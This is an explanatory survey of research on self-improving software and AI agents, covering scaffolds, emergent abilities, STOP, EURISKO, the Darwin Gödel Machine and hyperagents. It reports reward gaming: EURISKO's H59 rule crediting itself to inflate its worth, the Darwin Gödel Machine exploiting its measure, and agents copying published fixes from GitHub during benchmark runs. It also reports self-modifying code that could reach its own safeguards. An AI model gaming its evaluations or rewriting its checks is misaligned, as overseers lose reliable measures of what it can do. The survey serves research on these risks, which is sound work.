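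A language model takes this much further, because it bases each new token on a long stretch of preceding text and was trained on a lot of working code. Suppose a model is given the planner's source file and the library's instructions, and writes a correct connecting line in one attempt out of four. The missing information is then 2 bits instead of 60. The other 58 come from the model's training and the files it was given, much as the biased typewriter's eight bits came from existing replicators.

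The rule that each missing bit doubles the number of tries also becomes unreliable for a program with a language model attached. A model that misunderstands the library may make the same mistake on every attempt, so a hundred tries could be little more likely to succeed than one. The odds for blind search therefore don't apply to such a program. To estimate its odds, someone would have to give the model the actual files and count how often it succeeds.

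## Dormant abilities in trained models and what releases them

A new component can "wake" only an ability that a program already has. A language model trained on programs can already write code, and a short scaffold can add everything else that self-programming needs: a call to the new code, permission to write, an evaluator, retention and a goal. A route planner has no dormant ability to write code, so no component can release one.

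### Three meanings of "waking"

If a system can do more after an upgrade, the ability may have been present already but untriggered, it may have come with the new component, or further training may have created it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had an ability that its scaffold kept it from using. It scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record, the score rose to 38.3% without any change to the weights.

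That is a developer's account of its own model, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later measured a similar gap in another model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a scaffold that carried forward only the model's own notes, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning.

Web access can let an agent succeed by using other people's work rather than a dormant ability of its own. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested agents on repairing faults in real software projects. In 71% of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published repair from GitHub. Comparing scores with and without web access could therefore have made the project programmers' work look like an ability that the tool had released in the model. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

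van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, describe a purer case. A language model picks each piece of text by giving every possible next piece a score. They add the scores of a stronger "teacher" model, multiplied by a number *H*:

combined score = model's score + *H* × teacher's score

At *H* = 0 the model works without the teacher. As *H* grows, the teacher's scores dominate, until every model reaches the same accuracy, however weak it was, and the ability comes entirely from the teacher.

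Training can create a new ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small language models of five sizes through training, with ten runs per size, each from a different random starting point. One task was to continue a sequence that ran from 1 to 9 and then again from 1 to 8. The probability a model gave to the correct "9" stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

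The three cases can mix. Baherwani and colleagues also copied attention patterns from the version of the model just after the jump into the version just before it. These patterns set how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. Copying them restored most of the missing performance. The earlier model apparently had much of the machinery already, and the copied patterns supplied the rest.

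Training sometimes brings out latent abilities instead of creating new ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that this often happens in training done after the main phase, so that models with similar amounts of main training perform very differently.

Researchers can test where an ability comes from by adding the same component to a much weaker model. If the weaker model gains nothing, the component depends on something in the stronger one.

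### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, made this comparison for code that rewrites itself. They began with a "seed improver", a program of a few lines that receives another program, a way to score it and access to a language model. It works as follows:

1. It puts the program and a description of the scoring into a prompt that asks for a better version.
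2. It collects several candidates from the model.
3. It scores each candidate.
4. It returns the one with the highest score.

In symbols,

*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

where *I* is the improver, *u* the scoring function, *s* the original program, *L* the language model and *s*′ the new program.

The improver is itself a program, so it can take the place of *s*. It then needs a score of its own, and Zelikman and colleagues judge an improver by the programs it produces:

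*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over a set of tasks

Each task supplies its own *u* and *s*. In round *t*, the current improver works on its own code:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

For the route planner, *s* would be the search routine and *u* would reward short routes. A round of STOP would edit the program that edits the routine, and favour the version that led to the shortest routes. It wouldn't edit the routine itself for use on the vans.

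The main test task was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks out some positions in a string of ten bits, and the correct label depends on whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The program receives example strings, a few of them with wrong labels, and must predict the true labels of new strings. Zelikman and colleagues chose this task because it is hard, quick to score and not widely discussed online. They used 20 instances of the task to score programs during self-improvement and 50 new ones to test the result.

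With GPT-4, the average score over five runs began at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. Individual runs sometimes got worse, partly because an improver that is good at parity programs may not be good at improving improvers. For comparison, a hand-written loop that repeatedly built on the best program so far scored 64.2%.

GPT-4's edits replaced the seed's single step with recognisable search methods. Most often, the new improver kept a list of the best programs so far and worked on several of them. This resembles Tree of Thoughts, which was published after GPT-4's training data ended. Many other proposals were hopeless, such as changing random characters in the code. After ten rounds, one improver kept the three best solutions and switched between refining them and trying something new.

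The prompts for editing the improver never included the parity task, so the edits had to be fairly general. To test this, Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and applied it unchanged to five other tasks.

| Task | Starting program | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a programming-contest problem) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
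| Modified quadratic assignment (placing facilities at low cost) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false values that meet a list of conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (splitting a network to cut as many links as possible) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five, though by only 1.5 points on the assignment problem. Since the researchers picked a good improver to transfer, the table doesn't show how an average one would do.

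With weaker models, the same loop made things worse. GPT-3.5 began slightly ahead of GPT-4, at about 65%, because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's average then fell from round to round, and only three of its 25 runs (12%) gained 3% or more. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its edits did little damage to a short parity program but broke the longer improver. In other runs it settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended all progress. Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly because most of its edits were harmless changes, such as to wording or documentation.

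The component that let GPT-4 improve its own scaffold did not, on average, help GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. All three had the same loop, scoring and write access, but the model generating the code differed, and no part of STOP could make up for a poor one. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger scaffold with a larger budget might in principle help a weaker model.

According to the STOP paper, STOP is also not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. GPT-4 improved the code that calls it but did not get better at writing code. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also leaves its model frozen. STOP's scaffolds were probably no better than those experts write by hand, according to the paper. Nothing in STOP was spontaneous, since people wrote the loop, chose the score and started each run.

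Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022), in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, report an earlier code-writing model that went further in one respect by editing its own source code, including its architecture and the way it learned. They call it the first practical self-programming AI. Here too, the designers built the system to edit itself.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

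GPT-4 succeeded at a task on which GPT-3.5 mostly failed, and Zelikman and colleagues suggest that research on "emergent abilities" may explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues, who started that research in 2022, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Their appendix listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025). If they were right, a developer could train a slightly larger model and get an ability that smaller models had shown no sign of.

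Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the scorer accepts it only if all ten are right, and the model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Accuracy is then *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 11% when it is 80%, and 60% when it is 95%. The model improves steadily, but on a graph of accuracy the ability seems to appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that measures such as the probability of each correct token often rise smoothly where accuracy jumps.

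Later work supports each side in part. Changing the measure removes some jumps but leaves others "stubbornly emergent", a phrase *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) quotes from another paper. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests in which jumps remained under smooth measures, and suggests looking for jumps during training instead of across model sizes. The jump that Baherwani and colleagues found also appeared under a smooth measure, the probability of the right answer, which could have risen gradually. However, they worked with very small models and simple tasks.

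Chance may explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly in some studies and gradually in others. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that models of the same size tend to either succeed or fail at a task, depending on the random starting point of their training. The share of successful runs rises gradually as models grow, but a researcher who trains only one model of each size sees a sudden jump.

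*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a different explanation, in which larger models are simply better at using the examples and instructions in a prompt. If so, some abilities that seem new are dormant ones that the model now needs less help to show.

All of these changes happen during training or between one model and another, so adding a component to a frozen model can't cause one. But Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic still applies to an agent that has to get five steps right to improve its own code: find the right file, write an edit, run it, read the result and save the change. If it manages each step 60% of the time, it completes all five in about 8% of attempts. If better tools raise each step to 90%, it completes all five in 59% of attempts, and its owner could easily mistake that improvement for a dormant ability waking up.

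### How much a scaffold adds

Estimates of how much a scaffold (a "harness" in many papers) can raise a fixed model's score vary widely. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different browsing tools, so the gap doesn't only reflect how the scaffolds organise the work.

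Other reports give similar or larger figures. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. It also mentions a swing of nearly 48 points on a public leaderboard. *Position* (2026) finds differences of 20 points or more for Claude Opus 4.6 on command-line tasks.

Liu and Han object that most such comparisons run each pairing of model and scaffold only once. They cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. In their own experiment, they tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, repeated many of the runs, and found that no scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, they could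 rule out a difference of more than 5 points for eight of twelve comparisons.

Two other studies found similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) finds that accuracy barely changes between scaffolds for two of three open models, although the cost can double. METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. In its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell did no better than simpler ones with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

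A component probably matters most when it removes an obstacle that the model can't work around, and much less when it adds another way to edit files. This would help reconcile these results. OpenAI's large gain came from restoring a record that the old scaffold had been deleting. Liu and Han found few clear differences between their three scaffolds, all of which let the model read files, edit them and run code, one of them through a single command-line tool. One of those differences, a deficit of 8 to 9 points for one scaffold with one Qwen model, coincided with replies that hit a length limit and that the scaffold didn't continue.

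Coding accuracy usually depends more on the model than on which working scaffold it runs in. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 out of 45 in every scaffold, while the smaller Qwen3.6 passed 10 to 15. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the scaffold's score from 49.0% to 73.2%, and that complicated scaffolds were no more reliable than simple ones.

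Whether the scaffold or the model matters more can depend on cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a leaderboard that records accuracy and price, and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than models did. In some cases, the right scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. However, they used one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a different baseline would have given different figures.

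### Abilities that tests miss

A test with one scaffold and one spending limit can easily miss an ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces the term "evals gap" to the research group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail without tools but succeed with better support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for such abilities, and says that better prompting, tools and similar methods can improve a model's performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computation would.

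Sometimes the missing component is only a higher limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens, or short pieces of text, an agent could use on a computer-security task. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best agents could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. AISI says the longest task in that suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation. In a separate simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

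Raising the limit didn't help on a set of health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for example by running code. This matters for self-programming because a coding agent can test an edit this way, but not medical advice. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones, so a test that keeps its old limit may miss more of what models can do with each generation.

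### Predicting the effect of a component

Expert predictions about scaffolds have been poor. Starace registered several before collecting data, including that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold and that planning first would help with tasks that involve reading files. But on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7 gained more than the smaller Claude models, and planning first didn't help with the file-reading tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also saw the same scaffold help some models and hurt others, without a clear explanation. Finding out what a component will do for a model therefore requires testing the two together.

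A developer could test for a dormant self-programming ability without adding the component that might release it. For example, before giving an agent a file-writing tool, the developer could ask the model to improve the agent's source code, then save and test the edits by hand.

Occasional success is enough to matter. If a model writes a working improvement in a fraction *q* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

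1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

If *q* is 5%, a single attempt will probably fail, and a tester may conclude that the model can't do the task. Fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower because one model's attempts are not fully independent. When an attempt succeeds, a component with an evaluator and retention will find it and keep it. If *q* is zero, more attempts won't help.

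Hints can reveal something about models that never succeed at all. van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution and measured how accuracy changed with the amount. Even models that scored near zero unaided improved smoothly as the hints grew. In simplified form, their results follow

accuracy = σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)

where *C* is the logarithm of the computing used in training, *H* is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the data. Because the formula adds the two terms, a given amount of hinting has the same effect as a given increase in training.

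Using a teacher model's scores as the hint, they forecast the unaided accuracy of a model trained with 1,000 times more computing power than any model the forecast was based on. It was within 3 points of the true accuracy, 25.9%, while the usual method was off by 13 points.

This approach forecasts what larger models will do. It might also forecast how a new component would change an existing model, if the hint were part of a code edit. A model that can finish an edit from a rough outline is closer to self-programming than one that needs to be given every line but the last. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to be useful for long agent tasks but have tested them only on mathematics and exam questions.

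Success in any of these tests shows that an ability is present, but failure is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a better scaffold or a higher limit might still reveal it. AISI partly addresses this by raising the budget until the model's performance stops improving, and by treating any score that was still rising when the test ended as a lower bound.

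## Programs built to rewrite themselves, and where they stop

Researchers have tried since the 1970s to build programs that improve their own methods. They deliberately gave the systems below a generator, an evaluator and retention, but a flaw in one of these was often enough to stop the improvement or send it in the wrong direction. If a careful design can stall because one part is missing or flawed, a component that arrives by chance is less likely to succeed. This isn't proof, because an accident could in principle produce a design that nobody has tried.

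### EURISKO

The best-known early attempt grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1976 to invent mathematical concepts. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering old ones. For example, the code for "set of sets" checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for lists of lists, a sensible new concept.

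AM chose what to alter using heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and Brown attributed AM's ultimate limit to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

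Lenat's response was EURISKO, a program in which heuristics could edit heuristics. According to *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, it stored every heuristic as a record with labelled fields, just as it stored a number or a ship, so a heuristic that edited records could also edit heuristics. Each record had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which EURISKO adjusted according to results.

In one case, a heuristic recommended generalising any operator that had often succeeded, which led EURISKO to a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed its preliminary check more often but was relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tracked how well they worked, and kept one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This is level three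 of self-programming, because the program was changing the principles it used to make changes.

EURISKO's greatest success was in a wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, and let EURISKO simulate battles between variants. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote rules that favoured the winner's design. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. An earlier rule, that the best design is nearly but not quite extreme, helped the program quickly find a key ship for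 the new fleet.

Lenat had a large part in these wins. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Ren and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's similar judgement from 1987 that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on its user acting as an outside evaluator.

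Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the game. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

EURISKO was much worse at rewriting its own program. Lenat had stored its control loop as editable records so that EURISKO could improve it, but the program's changes "always resulted in bugs". EURISKO also replaced one test for equality with a faster, stricter one throughout its code. Most of these replacements caused bugs too, though a few were improvements. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, in which a random change is likely to cause an error.

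EURISKO's evaluator could also go wrong. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO kept H59 because this raised its worth, so the rule didn't need any notion of credit or deceit. The rules could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat added a small amount of protected code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. In another experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic that recommended deleting all machine-made heuristics. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

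Lenat thought such programs run out of discoveries because of the language in which they store their ideas. Small edits to AM's code often produced useful concepts because Lisp can express common mathematical ideas in a line or two. As AM built new concepts on old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and fewer edits were useful. Heuristics were a problem from the beginning because their conditions and actions took up blocks of about 60 lines on average, and edits to these blocks almost always produced useless or harmful rules. Over six years, Lenat divided the blocks into small fields of about three lines each, and edits began to work. But new subjects needed new kinds of field, about one for every seven heuristics that EURISKO found. In set theory and number theory, it found no powerful new heuristics.

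By Lenat's figures, about one in 500 of the plausible microchip devices EURISKO generated was interesting, so the search had to supply about 9 bits of missing information to find one. Lenat thought that one in a billion, or 30 bits, would have been out of reach in the 1980s. The language EURISKO used to express its candidates, which was mostly Lenat's work, had already supplied many bits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

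The Darwin Gödel Machine gets its edits from a language model, which can supply far more of the missing information than EURISKO's rules could. Like the Gödel machine, it rewrites its own code, but it judges the result by tests instead of proofs. Zhang and colleagues started it with one simple coding agent that could run commands and could view or replace whole files. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent is more likely to be picked if it has a high score and few working offspring.
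2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

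The agents made ordinary engineering improvements to themselves, such as adding tools to view part of a file and replace a single passage, making several attempts at each task, and using a model to choose the best attempt. The best agent matched the leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but it did not match the best closed-source agents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the system, each with one part disabled. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, and better agents never took over that task. Scores rose early on and then levelled off. The second kept no archive, and each working agent replaced the one before it, so a bad edit made later progress harder. Both versions ended with lower scores than the full system.

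The archive matters because improvement isn't always steady. Two agents in the line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements, as the route planner does with its routes, would have discarded both. A self-programming system may therefore have to keep some changes that look like failures, which makes retention harder to get right by accident.

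The agents could edit their own tools and working methods, but not the archive, the rule for choosing parent agents or the language model. The system also sometimes raised its score by exploiting the measure, without getting better at the intended task.

Flaws in SWE-bench make its figures less certain. Zhang and colleagues already thought that the benchmark was probably in the training data of language models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the version Zhang and colleagues used, during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Neither flaw easily explains a rise from 20% to 50%, because the same frozen model took the tests before and after, although a better scaffold might help a model use a solution it partly remembers.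 The score on Polyglot, which is less likely to be in the training data, also roughly doubled.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, so getting better at its task also makes it better at rewriting itself. This isn't true of most work. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry, which could become a better poet without getting better at editing its own code. Likewise, finding shorter routes doesn't make the route planner a better programmer.

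The proposed solution is a hyperagent, a single editable program that contains two agents. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. At the start, the task agent only passes the task to a frozen language model and returns the reply. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

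They tried this on two jobs at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing reward functions to make the robot walk forward. The final test was to write one that makes it raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

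The experiment is the closest so far to a direct test of the claim about a new component, because Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system while keeping the model and the tasks the same. They ran each version five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median score of the best agents on new tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
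| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Editable meta agent and archive | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

In every version, the language model could write code and edit files, and had explicit instructions to improve the agent. On the paper-review task, the typical run still made no progress unless the program could both edit the part that did the improving and go back to earlier versions. A program can therefore receive a capable code generator, permission to rewrite itself and a way to test the results, and still fail to improve in 100 rounds.

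However, the failures were not universal. The upper limit of 0.560 means at least one run without an archive reached that score in paper review. In robotics, the version with a fixed meta agent made clear progress. The scoring rules were also strict, because an agent that failed the preliminary test in one job received no further testing in either.

The zeros in paper review also make the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its replies weren't in the format the scoring program required, and Zhang and colleagues caution that part of the early gain came from learning this format. A program that answered by coin toss in the right format would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 didn't require any judgement about papers. A hand-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630.

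Zhang and colleagues also tested the original Darwin Gödel Machine on these jobs. Its instructions for improvement are written for coding, and it scored 0.0 on both. After the researchers rewrote those instructions by hand for each job, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Letting the program edit its own method of improvement therefore helped about as much as having a person tailor it. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, which Zhang and colleagues consider comparable to the earlier system's result.

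### Learning how to improve

A program might get better at reviewing papers without getting better at improving itself. To measure the two abilities separately, Zhang and colleagues moved agents from the finished runs to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

| Part carried over from earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
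|---|---|
| None | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The graders also started at 0.0 because their output was in the wrong format, so these gains too include learning the format. But the inexperienced meta agent usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds, while the experienced ones succeeded.

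Much of what the meta agents had learned was good record-keeping. They had written code that logged the score of every version and checked whether recent scores were better than older ones. They also kept notes, which later versions consulted before making further edits. In one note, they recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two.

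This is evidence that a program can improve its own method of improvement, but not that the process speeds up. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system for 200 rounds on the grading job, with the meta agent free to edit itself. Runs that began with experienced agents reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, and point out that the tasks, the tests and the language model were fixed. The rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments.

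A follow-up applies the method to software more like the route planner. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used one agent to rewrite optimisation programs, which search for the best solution to a problem, and a second agent to rewrite the instructions for both. They scored each program by how much of the gap between its starting solution and the best possible one it closed:

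score = (starting cost − final cost) / (starting cost − lowest possible cost)

Yu and colleagues report that after 100 rounds, the system had produced programs that were better than recent human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. These programs were still optimisation software, because that was what the score rewarded. The system's ability to work across all three kinds of problem came largely from the language model, which Yu and colleagues had supplied.

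### The frozen-model ceiling

All these recent systems keep the same language model throughout. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that this sets a final limit on how far they can improve. Their argument begins with simple arithmetic. Let *V*₀ be the quality of a system's work at the start, *B* the highest quality that any edit within its reach could give, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on the gains from successive rounds. Then

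*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀

If the system starts at 0.2 and can reach at most 0.5, its gains can't add up to more than 0.3. So at most 30 rounds can improve it by 0.01 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

The limit *B* can rise if the system gains access to new edits. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation. In later rounds, it can use the script to check changes it previously couldn't, so it can reach better programs even though its model hasn't changed. They assume, however, that each frozen model has an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold it can build will exceed, so going further would require changing the model itself.

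The Darwin Gödel Machine results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues tested other models in both the starting scaffold and the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Frozen model | Score with starting scaffold | Score with best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

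The three models performed almost equally with the starting scaffold but differed widely with the improved one. The starting scaffold may have held all three back, with each model's own limits becoming important once the scaffold improved. Alternatively, a scaffold developed with one Claude model may suit other Claude models better than it suits o3-mini.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' own evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. They had agents revise their work over four rounds on 55 programming tasks. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per further round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But the agents solved the easier tasks first, which left fewer and harder tasks for later rounds. The researchers also found that the amount of code changed usually fell over the course of a session in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. Human programmers showed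 the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so a ceiling in the model isn't needed to explain it.

Benchmarks make it harder to tell when a system has stopped improving. Any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks solved, must eventually stop rising even if the system continues to improve, so a flat curve may reflect the limit of the test.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have designed an experiment that could decide the question, but they haven't run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

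- no tools;
- the ability to run tests;
- the ability to search code as well;
- the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

The researchers would test every scaffold on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, recording the gain in each round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts. If better scaffolds raised that share, they would be extending the range of tasks the model could solve. If the share stayed flat, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for those scaffolds.

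Using more agents doesn't remove the ceiling either. If a system always picks the best answer from several agents, it may reach the best agent's limit sooner, but it can't exceed that limit. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 runs with models from one family, more than half failed on the same 23 of the 55 tasks, so a vote would have failed on those too.

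### Systems that change their own weights

A system could get past a limit set by its weights by changing them. In SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues described in 2025, a language model generates edits that drive an update to its own weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues count this among the methods that can raise the limit. Each update changes the model that writes the next edit, so its ability to write edits can improve along with the rest of the system. That ability can also get worse, which would affect every later round unless someone had kept the old weights.

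Ren and colleagues describe updates to the model as slower but more stable than changes to the scaffold, which are easier to reverse. Model updates also need much more computing. Zhang and colleagues imagine a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that rewrites its own training program, but they left this for later work because training a large model takes so much computation.

An agent often uses its language model over the internet, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. A new component that lets such an agent edit its own files gives it access to the scaffold but not to the weights, which are on another company's computers. To retrain itself, the agent would need a copy of the weights, a training program and enough computing power to run it, none of which a file-editing tool provides.

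### AI-written code at Anthropic

The companies that develop language models do have all of these, and at Anthropic the current model already does much of the programming. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add that the company's engineers increasingly give Claude a goal without specifying the method.

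This is Anthropic's report about its own product, and the share of merged code measures only one part of AI research. It leaves out choosing what to study, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's engineers also set the goals and wanted the code written, so this is not a case of spontaneous self-programming.

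## Unplanned self-extension in working software

EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents were built to improve themselves. If software can also start doing this by accident, the evidence should come from outside such projects, where huge numbers of programs run for years on connected computers. The best-documented accidents are viruses that merged with other malicious programs, and language-model agents that went beyond their limits. None of these programs rewrote itself and became general, although some of the agents came closer than any conventional software.

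### The idea of a network that wakes up

The broadest version of the idea concerns whole networks rather than a particular program. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, suggested that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, perhaps while only adjusting some parameters. But he discusses networks mainly as a way of amplifying human intelligence. Because the users would still supply much of the ability, such a network wouldn't show that software can become general by itself.

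According to Salon (1997), George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines* proposes that fragments of software copy themselves across the internet, much as DNA copies itself in living cells. In this account, the fragments that work survive and the others disappear, until an unplanned new kind of intelligence emerges.

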